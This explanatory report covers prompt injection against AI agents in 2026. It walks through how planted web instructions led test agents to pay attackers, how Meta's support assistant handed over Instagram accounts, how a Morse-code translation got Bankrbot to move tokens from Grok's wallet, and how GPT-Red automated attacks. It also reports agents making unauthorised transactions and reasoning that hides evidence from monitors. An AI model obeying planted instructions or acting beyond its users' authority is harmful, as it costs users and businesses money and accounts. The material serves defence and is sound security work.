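In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two malicious campaigns and tested how models responded to them. Zscaler sells software that detects sites like those used in the campaigns. The first campaign used a website for a fake Python library. Its creator had filled the site with search terms to raise its search ranking. An agent trying to fix a programming error might visit the site and find hidden instructions to buy a $3 licence key. The page offered a Stripe checkout link and code for sending about 0.0012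 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet.

The researchers built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models. The agent made the payment with four of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The payments were executed within the test but involved no real money. The agent had no spending limit, and its instructions encouraged it to work independently. The four models are 15 per cent of those tested, which does not mean that the page would have a 15 per cent chance of succeeding against a typical agent.

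The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text instructed models to recommend the fake site as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when the researchers also included the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was given other sources as well, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was given only the fake site. This campaign did not request a payment, but a user who trusted the recommendation might later lose money on the site.

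Zscaler also checked the wallet from the first campaign for payments. The wallet had received some, but they were larger than the amount the page requested, and the researchers suggest they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent sent it, because the page also showed its payment options to human visitors. Payments through the Stripe link would not appear in the wallet. The available evidence therefore neither shows nor rules out that an agent paid.

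According to SC Media, Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects that the attacker chose small amounts to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry in an incident monitor, says that the campaigns caused financial losses. That summary is AI-generated, and Zscaler's report does not support the claim.

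### Stolen accounts and cryptocurrency

The largest confirmed case of harm through a customer-service agent involved account changes at Meta. In March 2026, Meta announced the full deployment across Facebook and Instagram of an AI support system that could act on users' accounts, according to *AI Security Incident Case* by the security vendor NSFOCUS. Attackers then used the system to take over Instagram accounts.

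Schneier on Security's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) reproduces a press account of the method, based on a video posted online. The attacker used a VPN to appear near the account's owner, which avoided Instagram's automatic protections. He then asked the assistant to add a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a verification code to that address and, when he typed the code into the chat, offered him a button to reset the password.

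The code proved only that the attacker controlled the new email address, and nothing else in the process established that he owned the Instagram account. He never needed access to the victim's email. Security Affairs' *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* quotes TechCrunch's confirmation that the attacker's mailbox in the video had received the code.

Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers briefly posted pro-Iranian material on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, other attackers took short usernames, which can sell for six-figure sums, and resold them on Telegram. An account change can therefore be worth a lot of money even when the agent has no payment tool.

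PointGuard AI's *Meta Support Chatbot Hands Over Instagram Accounts*, a security vendor's summary of reporting by SecurityWeek, says the attacks ran from mid-April to 31 May. Meta said at most 20,225 accounts could have been affected, so attackers may have taken over fewer. The company disabled the recovery tool and cancelled the password reset links the tool had produced. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that takeovers continued for a day after Meta first said it had fixed the problem.

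It isn't clear that this was prompt injection in the strict sense. The attackers seem to have made a plain request, and the assistant carried it out. They overrode its instructions only if those instructions required it to check who owned the account. Either way, the assistant was a confused deputy, because it used its own access to do something the attackers had no authority to do.

On 4 May 2026, an AI agent called Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens to an attacker from a cryptocurrency wallet assigned to the X account of Grok, the platform's AI chatbot. Bankrbot sends cryptocurrency when users ask it to in X posts, and its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for each account that interacts with it. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at the time between $155,000 and $200,000.

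The attacker needed only to post publicly on X, although he reportedly first sent the wallet a digital membership token that expanded what the wallet could do. He then posted a message containing Morse code and got Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained an instruction to Bankrbot to transfer the tokens, and Bankrbot treated this as a request from the wallet's owner. The attacker never obtained the wallet's private key.

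Grok's translation led to a theft only because Bankrbot accepted any suitable command from Grok's account, even when the words had come from a stranger. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but its developers left out that protection when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stronger block on Grok's account. Bankr also lets account owners turn off transactions requested through replies on X.

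Bankr's developer said that 80 per cent of the funds had been returned and that the rest would be discussed with the token's community. The attacker deleted the original post, so some details are less certain than the transfer itself, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes much of the sequence as reported or alleged. The case is still much stronger evidence of a loss than the web campaigns, because Bankrbot publicly reported the transfer and the blockchain recorded it.

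### The lack of a confirmed refund fraud

Refund agents have the same basic weakness as Bankrbot, but there is no confirmed case of fraud by prompt injection against them. They may not yet be common or powerful enough to attract many attackers. A dishonest customer can also tell the shop that her parcel never arrived, as people did before companies used AI agents, which is easier than injection and may get her money back.

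Such fraud may also have happened without becoming public. The refund would look ordinary in the payment records, so the shop might never connect it to the conversation that caused it. If it did, it might prefer not to announce a small loss. Banks have a better view of payments across many companies, but they too have described the danger as a possibility. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports a warning from a group of global banks that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

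Social media posts are poor evidence of whether a chatbot has been manipulated. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* examines viral claims that people had persuaded McDonald's support assistant to write computer code. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fake. Chipotle said that a similar image of its chatbot was Photoshopped and that the chatbot did not use generative AI.

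Even a genuine screenshot of an agent promising a refund shows only what the model wrote. To confirm fraud, the company would need a record that the agent called the refund tool, proof that the payment went through, and evidence that the customer was not entitled to the refund.

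## The view that the model should recognise and refuse the attack

The model receives the whole conversation, while the business API would receive only an order number, an amount and a card. If the shop's customer tells the agent that her new jumper fits well, then later says the parcel never came and asks for her 80 dollars back, the model can detect that the two statements conflict. It could also catch a refund request planted in a delivery note, because it has the message in which the employee asked only for the status of some orders.

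The people who want the model to stop the attack are mostly model developers and companies that sell filters. Their approach suits a small shop because training and filters can cover every tool at once, including one the shop forgot to restrict, and the shop gets better training by switching to a newer model. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and was more excited by this resistance than by the model's other test scores.

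### Training a model to rank instructions

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above tool output. OpenAI trains the model on conversations in which these sources conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. If the customer says the 14-day rule no longer applies, a well-trained model keeps to the rule because only the shop can change it.

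This ranking applies to instructions and doesn't settle whom to believe about facts. The customer's instructions rank above any from `find_order`, but the shop needs the model to believe `find_order` over her about the delivery date. The model must also know where each piece of text came from, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge this largely by style. A customer who pastes in a forged tool result supplies a false fact without contradicting the shop's instructions, and the shop's own rule then calls for a refund.

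### Training against an automated attacker

Developers also train models on examples of injections. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) argues that existing ways of finding these attacks don't scale, and that OpenAI's latest models had already reached the top of the common robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to attack its other models.

According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again, earning a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defending models earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, and as they improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. Rewarding the finished task matters to a shop because a model that refused every refund would prevent refund fraud but also deny refunds to customers who were owed them. OpenAI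 found no change in its scores for unnecessary refusals.

GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of a set of indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of them. OpenAI then tested it on an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut one item's price to 50 cents, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards are being tested. A billing agent can take similar actions, and the attacker only needed to be able to send text to the vending agent.

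OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3. One of these attacks, Fake Chain-of-Thought, appears from its name to imitate the model's own reasoning, much as the attacker in Amit's example imitated a reply from Varda. It fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time and now fools GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol fails against 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections overall. Because OpenAI trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, that figure is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who uses other methods.

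### Filters on messages and tool results

A builder can add a classifier, a separate model that scores how likely a text is to contain an injection. The agent's software can run it on the customer's message, on each tool result before the main model reads it, or on the main model's proposed tool call. If the score is too high, the software blocks the text or stops the call. Microsoft, for example, offers a filter called Prompt Shields and uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

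Safeguards added to a model can matter more than the model's own training. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 controlling a web browser, 31.5 per cent of attack attempts succeeded with reasoning mode on and no safeguards, compared with 0.5 per cent with Anthropic's safeguards on.

Screening every tool result takes time and money, so a builder might want to screen only the most dangerous one. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) studied which one that is. A ReAct agent writes out its reasoning between tool calls. Rashidi wrote 20 office tasks, such as summarising a financial report, each designed to take three tool calls. He planted an instruction in the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool result and ran all 20 tasks once for each position. An attack succeeded if the agent made a tool call containing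 the attacker's chosen target, such as the attacker's email address.

GPT-4o-mini made the attacker's call in 12 of 20 runs when the instruction was in the first tool result, 4 of 20 when it was in the second, 2 of 20 when it was in the third, and never when it came later. The first result therefore accounted for 67 per cent of the 18 successful attacks. Rashidi concludes that cleaning only the first result would deal with most of the risk, and that the work involved would stay the same however many tools the agent calls.

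Rashidi did not run a filter, so the 67 per cent assumes one that catches everything in the first result. It also depends on his tasks. He shows that the success rate at each position is the chance that the agent reaches the instruction multiplied by the chance that it then obeys:

- first result: 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60
- second result: 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20
- third result: 0.35 × 0.29 = 0.10

Most of the drop after the first result occurs because the agent finished before it reached the instruction. An agent with longer tasks would read more of the later results. An attacker who knew the builder screened only the first result could plant the instruction in the second, which worked in three of the four file-reading tasks.

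The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not make the attacker's call in any run. When the instruction was in the first result, the model called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so it avoided some attacks by not doing the work. In the other 11, it used at least one tool but did not follow the instruction.

Rashidi also varied the wording, with 20 runs for each version. Instructions that claimed urgency or authority succeeded in 60 per cent of runs, those that gave the agent a new role in 75 per cent, and a plain request in 25 per cent. The samples were too small to establish these differences, but a filter that looks for words such as "override" would miss the plain requests and the role assignments. Instructions close to the agent's task also seemed to work better. The agent would forward a financial report it had just read, but it never added a secret recipient to a thank-you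 email. A planted note asking for a refund would be close to the task of an agent that handles delivery complaints.

### Monitoring the whole session

A filter that examines one message at a time can miss an attack spread over several. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco, which sells security products, found that a model's resistance to single messages did not reliably predict its resistance to longer conversations. Session monitoring addresses this by tracking what a customer has asked so far. A question about the agent's abilities is ordinary, but the same question followed by requests for argument names and raw tool output looks more like reconnaissance.

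Amit argues that the questioning, the forged result and the final request each leave a pattern that software can detect. He says that checks in the business API catch only the last step, and that "a mature defense detects attacks earlier". He gives no detection rate for Akamai's own filter and doesn't say how many honest customers it would flag.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that checks all of the model's tool-using work outside the company for signs that the model itself is misbehaving. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, which makes a monitor that reads this reasoning less dependable.

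### Developers' results for their 2026 models

OpenAI tested Astra on its own collections of automated attacks. The model resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 99.79 per cent of indirect ones. The earlier figure for indirect injections was 96.23 per cent. This matches the 3.77 per cent failure rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives for GPT-5.6 Sol.

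OpenAI and Anthropic also report results on attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Gray Swan has run a large public competition in indirect injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's version of the test used 1,810 attacks meant to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments. The test measures whether an attack redirects the agent, not whether a real payment system would carry out the call.

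Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) includes the Gray Swan results from Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5. The table compares them with OpenAI's. Each figure is the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the number of attempts shown.

| Model | Published by | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% |
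| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 | 0.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has a different score in each company's test, so the attacks or the test conditions must have differed. The table therefore doesn't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack as Opus 5. Within each company's test, though, the newer model did much better than the older one.

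An attacker is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 5, a 0.2 per cent chance per attempt would grow to about 3 per cent over 15 attempts. The reported figure is lower, at 2.0 per cent, which suggests that the successes cluster in a few scenarios where the model is weak. An attacker who finds one of these scenarios can use it again.

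Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with up to 200 attempts. According to VentureBeat, when the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. The later Opus 5 is more resistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. A shop's billing agent may differ from all of these test environments.

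OpenAI also measured how often its models made unauthorised transactions in workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 38.0 per cent of cases and Astra in 6.8 per cent. When OpenAI gave the models a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 7.4 and 4.3 per cent. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so these rates do not show how often models make unauthorised transactions in everyday use. The results suggest that a model that resists nearly every injection in one test can still make unauthorised transactions in another.

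### What a filter could see at the shop

The customer first asks when the shop gives refunds, as honest customers do every day. Her question about the agent's tools is a little less common, and her request to see the raw order record is odd enough for a session monitor to flag. The best chance to detect the attack comes when she pastes in the forged record. A filter on her message could look for text laid out like the output of `find_order`, which a customer would rarely have reason to type. A filter that screened only tool results would miss the forgery because it arrives in a customer's message.

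In the indirect attack, `find_order` is probably the first tool the agent calls, so a filter on the first result would examine the planted delivery note. The filter might detect a command to issue a refund, but a note claiming that the carrier lost the parcel contains no command, and nor does a customer's message making the same claim.

A false claim about a delivery can use the same words as a true one. Suppose 1,000 customers tell a shop that their parcels never arrived, and 20 of them are lying. If all the messages read alike, a filter that stopped the 20 would also stop the other 980. Training the filter on more injections wouldn't help, because the dishonest messages don't contain any.

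The model can do better than a filter here, since it can compare the claim with the date in `find_order`. It can refuse the refund without recognising an attack, just by relying on the real record and applying the 14-day rule. This fails if the customer has already changed the record through another tool so that it matches the claim. The model would also miss the customer with the jumper if she opened a new chat before claiming that the parcel never came, unless the shop kept her earlier conversation and gave it to the model.

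### Whether developers expect to solve the problem

Developers describe large gains but have been careful about promising a complete solution. In December 2025, OpenAI said that some injection attacks on AI browsers would probably never go away (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). When Anthropic expanded access to its browser agent, it warned that every web page an agent visits could carry an attack. PYMNTS described a 1 per cent attack success rate in Anthropic's tests as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

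The Decoder's more hopeful headline about Opus 5 came after these statements and is based on a better model. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate against that model was still 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts, and thousands of people may have access to a shop's chat window. Amit, who sells a filter, tells companies to accept that "the model is not a security boundary".

OpenAI has also added protection that does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Blockchain News describes a ChatGPT safeguard called Safe Url, which detects when the agent is about to send conversation data to an outside party and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. The article compares this to a customer-support worker who can issue refunds only up to a limit set by a separate system.

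## The view that the business API must verify every request

A refund limit can also sit in the business API, where it applies to every request. Web-security practitioners would put most of the protection there. They reason that the shop's agent calls `issue_refund` for anyone who can persuade it to, so anyone who can open the chat window can reach the refund function. PortSwigger therefore tells developers to enforce access rules in the applications the model communicates with, "rather than expecting the model to self-police". It also warns against relying on instructions in the prompt, which an attacker can usually get around.

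In its 2025 text on excessive agency, OWASP similarly advises builders to put authorisation in the systems that receive the agent's requests. It also recommends complete mediation, which means those systems check every request against policy, even when it comes from a caller they trust.

On this view, most of the attacks demonstrated so far are old authorisation errors in which the caller is now an AI agent. Tenable's travel agent gave out three customers' card details because nothing checked whose reservations they were. Meta's support assistant attached a new email address to an Instagram account without checking that the person asking owned the account. A web form with either fault would be just as easy to abuse, and developers have long known how to fix one with ordinary code, which applies the same check however persuasive the request is.

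### What each control stops

The API must identify the customer before it can check anything about her, and a shared service key doesn't identify her. Indusface, which sells protection for web applications, recommends running each tool under an identity tied to the user, with only that user's rights, and never using privileged service accounts for general model operations. If every call carried a token from the customer's login, `get_payment` could return only her own payments, whatever she persuaded the model to request.

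A customer has no right to issue refunds, so when the agent uses her token, `issue_refund` must become a request that the API approves or rejects. The model can still misjudge whether she qualifies, but the API decides whether to release the money. Aikido, another security vendor, also recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover only the current task. An attacker who stole one and called the API directly would have little time to use it.

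Once the API has identified the user, it can check that the order belongs to them by looking it up in its own database and comparing the owner with the user named in the token. This stops the customer who gives the agent the number of somebody else's late order. The same check would have limited Tenable's agent to the user's own reservations, however many API calls it made.

Some fields should be read-only even to the record's owner. A traveller may change her travel dates but not the price, which Tenable's agent cut to zero. An API can allow such a change when its update function saves every field it receives. It should instead have a list of the fields a customer may change and reject any others. At the invented shop, the delivery date should not be on that list. If customers can report a missing parcel, the API should save the report in a separate field so that it doesn't overwrite the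 carrier's record.

The free flight at Varda was possible because the payment identifier was never looked up. Amit explains that the design relied on the agent to have checked it already. He recommends that the flights server look for the identifier in the payments database before issuing a booking.

Checking only that the identifier exists would not stop Amit's attacker, who already held a genuine one from the test booking he had paid for. That payment was for $487.50, and the flight he wanted cost $602.24. The server should therefore also check that the payment succeeded, came from this customer, matches the fare and has not been used for an earlier booking.

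A refund should go only to the card or account that paid, so that an attacker can't choose where the money goes. *Tool Chain Manipulation and Injection*, a risk description from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, includes an attack in which a customer-service request leads the agent to use a payment tool with altered beneficiary details, and the money goes to the attacker. This rule would block the attack when the payment is a refund.

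The API should also cap each refund at the amount paid minus any earlier refunds. If a customer paid 80 dollars and has already been refunded 30, the API should refuse any refund above 50. If it didn't subtract earlier refunds, a customer whose order really was late could collect the full 80 dollars each time she got the agent to request it.

### The refund check as code

The function below combines these controls for the billing agent. The token comes from the customer's login. The model supplies only the order number and the amount, because the function no longer accepts a destination.

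```
function issue_refund(token, order_id, amount):
    customer = verify_login(token)
    order    = orders.find(order_id)
    refuse unless order exists and order.owner == customer
    refuse unless order.delivered_on is empty
    refuse unless today > order.placed_on + 14 days

    lock the payment record for this order:
        payment   = payments.find(order.payment_id)
        refuse unless payment exists and payment.status == "paid"
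        remaining = payment.amount - total(payment.earlier_refunds)
        refuse unless 0 < amount <= remaining
        save a refund of amount against payment

    send amount to payment.original_method
```

Suppose the customer placed her 80-dollar order on 1 September, the parcel arrived on the 5th, and she opens the chat on the 20th. She pastes in the forged record with no delivery date, and the model treats it as genuine. The shop's software sends the API her token, her order number and an amount of 80 dollars. Her login is genuine and the order is hers, so the request passes the ownership check. The API then reads `delivered_on` from the shop's database, finds 5 September and rejects the request. The forged record exists only in the conversation, which the API never reads.

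Without the delivery check, the refund would go through, because the customer ordered more than 14 days ago, she paid, she has had no earlier refund, and 80 dollars is exactly what remains. Checking who she is and what she owns would not stop it. The shop also has to copy its refund rule from the system prompt into the code.

The same function gives these results for other attacks:

| What the customer tries | What the API does |
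|---|---|
| She gives the number of another customer's late order | Refuses, because she isn't the owner |
| Her own order is late, and she asks for 800 dollars | Refuses, because only 80 remains |
| She gets 80 dollars for a late order, then asks again in a new chat | Refuses, because nothing remains |
| Her own order is late, and she wants the money on a friend's card | Pays the original card |
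| She skips the agent and sends the request herself | Applies the same checks |
| She first uses another tool to blank the delivery date | Pays, unless that field is read-only |

The lock matters because a model can request several tool calls at once. If two requests for 80 dollars arrived together, each could read a remaining balance of 80 before the other had saved its refund, and the shop would pay 160. With the lock, the second request waits until the first has finished.

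The ownership check has to be different for an employee who uses the agent to work through complaints. Her token identifies her, not the customer, and she may refund any customer, so the API would check her role instead. The other checks still apply, so a planted delivery note might cause a refund she didn't ask for, but only on a late order and only to the card used to pay for it. Because the function relies on the shop's records, a refund can pass every check and still be wrongful.

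### The controls in OWASP's lists

OWASP keeps separate lists of the main risks for APIs, for applications built on language models and for agents. The latest edition of the API list appears to be from 2023. It calls a missing ownership check broken object level authorisation. A price that customers can change is a case of broken object property level authorisation. This category combines two from the 2019 edition, according to Wallarm's *OWASP API Security Top-10 Risks for 2023 Released*. They were mass assignment, in which a caller sets fields that should be off limits, and excessive data exposure, in which the API returns more than it should. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* quotes the release notes, which attribute both to a failure to check permissions on individual properties. Wallarm and Akamai both sell API security products.

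The 2023 edition also added a category for sensitive business flows, mainly to cover automated overuse, such as bots buying up tickets. The shop's 14-day rule doesn't fit any of these categories well because it is specific to that shop. A tester who worked through the API list could confirm that customers see only their own orders and still miss the fault that costs the shop 80 dollars.

OWASP (2026) published its current list of security risks for language-model applications in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which covers the shared service key. The last entry, improper output handling, is also relevant because the arguments of a tool call are text that the model wrote. Citadelo, a security-testing firm, advises builders to treat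 all model output as untrusted input before it reaches a database or another system.

When OWASP announced the new edition, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said security has to start from "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what the system can access, decide and do.

OWASP (2025) released its list of risks for agentic applications in December 2025, and two entries cover most of the refund attacks. The first is tool misuse and exploitation, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as an agent misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. The second is identity and privilege abuse, which covers agents that reuse or leak credentials they have inherited. Aikido gives the confused deputy as an example of the second.

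Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a security vendor's guide to the OWASP list, gives the advice closest to the pseudocode. For tool misuse, Akto recommends validating arguments and resource identifiers before a call runs, and enforcing authorisation independently of the agent's reasoning. It also recommends monitoring for sequences of calls that look legitimate individually but together do something unauthorised. The refund function can't detect such sequences because it examines only one request at a time.

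### Attacks on the agent's own user

The API's checks stop callers from getting things they aren't entitled to, but they help much less when the victim is the person the agent works for. In General Analysis's coupon demonstration, Claude used the Stripe account of a business owner, who is allowed to create any coupon. Zscaler's test agent paid for a fake licence key with funds it was allowed to spend. In both cases, a payment API would receive a valid credential and a request for a permitted action. At bunq, the assistant only displayed a phishing message, so there was no payment request to refuse.

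The claim that most attacks are old authorisation errors is therefore more convincing when a customer is trying to cheat a company than when a planted instruction makes an agent act against its user. PortSwigger says only that proper privilege control can mitigate indirect injection "to some extent".

### Banks and agents that use customers' passwords

US banks face this difficulty with agents they didn't build. Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 22 October that major banks were detecting third-party agents inside customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents their usernames and passwords, which most banks' rules forbid. Mills's unnamed sources also said some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. One bank executive described struggling to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had "gone rogue".

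An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do anything the customer can. Its requests pass an ownership check because the accounts belong to that customer. The bank then has little basis for distinguishing a transfer the customer wanted from one caused by a planted instruction. Mills doesn't attribute any of the agents' behaviour to prompt injection, but an injected agent could look the same to the bank.

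PYMNTS's *AI Agents Finally Get Access Without the Password* describes an integration by 1Password and Anthropic that lets Claude complete tasks requiring a login without the credentials reaching the model. An attacker then can't get the model to reveal the password, but once Claude has logged in as the customer, an injected instruction could still lead it to misuse whatever the account allows.

Several banks, including JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi, have responded by restricting third-party agents. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking them, according to Mills's sources, although a spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that letting in just any outside agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*.

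Mills reports that most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, similar to the access they already give budgeting apps. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* gives two examples. Citi doesn't let agents log in or make transactions, but customers can let approved providers read their account data. Charles Schwab, a brokerage, is developing an MCP connection through which agents could retrieve balances and do research without moving money. MCP doesn't make a connection read-only by itself, so Schwab's permissions would have to impose that limit. In both cases the agent gets less access than it would have with the customer's password.

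It is hard to judge how serious the problem was. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says that two people confirmed the restrictions to Reuters, but that there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money. An industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials, which seems to conflict with the executive's account in Axios. The number of attempts may also be small, as Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week.

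Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* points out that an agent could move a customer's idle cash to an outside account with a higher return, and the bank would lose deposits. The article also says Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are changing their service terms to clarify liability and restrict automated access. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* says Bank of America is still developing rules on who would be liable for a payment that an agent authorised.

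A shop that wants its agent to pay refunds can't adopt a read-only policy. The approach of Robinhood, another brokerage, would suit it better. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* says that Robinhood's accounts for agents keep their funds separate, set limits and include a kill switch, though the customer bears the risk. A shop could similarly pay its agent's refunds from a small separate balance, which would cap its losses even if the refund check had a mistake.

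### Back ends written for trusted callers

Many companies would struggle to follow the practitioners' advice because their developers wrote the back end, the systems behind the API, for internal callers they trusted. For example, a refund function might have served a staff screen for ten years. The clerk checked the delivery date, and the function checked only that the request came from the staff system. If the shop replaces the clerk with an agent and leaves the function unchanged, nothing reliably checks the delivery date. Hardy's compiler failed in a similar way.

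Adding the check may mean changing old code that other systems depend on, and the shop may not own that code. A payment company can cap a refund at the amount paid because it holds the payment record, but it usually has no record of when the parcel arrived.

Practitioners reply that APIs already can't assume their callers are trustworthy. PortSwigger compares attacks on LLM integrations to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker uses a server to reach a system they can't access directly. Similarly, a shop that connects a public chat window to an internal refund function has opened that function to the public, whether or not it can afford to rewrite the code.

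The shop may not have to rewrite much of its old system. It can put a small refund service containing the check above in front of that system, and make the agent, the staff screen and the website all use the service. The service can read delivery dates from the shop's database and then call the payment company, so this also works when someone else owns the payment API. American Banker reports similar advice for banks, to route agents through a controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules.

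The refund check works only if nobody can bypass the service. The shop must take the old key away from the agent's software and make the old refund function reject requests that don't come from the service, including those from other machines on the shop's own network. It must also find every function that can change a record the check relies on, such as the tool for correcting a delivery status. Until then, it can limit the agent to looking up orders and let staff issue the refunds.

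## The view that the agent's software must check every call

A shop that can't change its refund system can still change the software that runs its agent's tool calls. The agent's builder usually controls that software, and some security researchers want to put the main protection there. They assume an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, so they design the surrounding code to limit what a deceived model can do.

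Supporters of this view propose two kinds of design. With per-call authorisation, the software checks each call's actual values before running it. With provenance tracking, the software records where each piece of data came from, so that a stranger's text can't determine which tool the agent uses or whom it pays.

### What three agent frameworks check

Many builders start from a framework, a ready-made library that handles the tool-call loop. Frameworks commonly provide capability gating, which lets the builder decide in advance which tools the agent may use. A shop could use gating to keep `issue_refund` away from an agent that only answers questions about deliveries. However, if an agent has the tool, gating does not limit which order it refunds or where it sends the money.

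In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. He checked whether their code compares the actual argument values in a model's tool call with a policy before the tool runs, and stops the call if the values violate the policy. All three products offered capability gating, but none made this check by default.

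LangChain finds the tool by name, generally checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. Builders can attach code that observes the call, but that code isn't guaranteed to be able to stop it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then passes it the model's arguments. In either framework, builders can add a step where a person approves the call. Stripe's toolkit lets builders restrict the available actions and use a key with limited permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model supplies.

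Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed tool call of the kind a deceived model might emit, to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain executed the call in a mock payment system. A companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex.

The audit covers only particular versions of public code and tests no live service. It reports no formal vulnerability, because the frameworks leave authorisation to the builder by design. Mellafe Zuvic also couldn't inspect Stripe's hosted MCP server, which may check more than the toolkit does. His findings apply when a builder relies on the defaults.

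### ScopeGate on a refund call

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote an open-source program called ScopeGate as a remedy. It contains no language model. A builder can put it inside the agent's software, in a proxy beside that software or in a central gateway, as long as every call with a real effect passes through ScopeGate.

Suppose the shop writes a policy for its billing agent that permits refunds of up to 100 dollars. When a customer logs in, the shop's software adds her own order numbers and her own card to the policy, before the model reads anything. ScopeGate then takes each proposed refund through five stages:

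1. Scope: the policy must list the tool. A call to a misspelt or unknown tool fails here.
2. Authorisation: each restricted argument must match a permitted value. A stranger's order number or a friend's card fails, however well formed it is.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be an ordinary number between 0 and 100.
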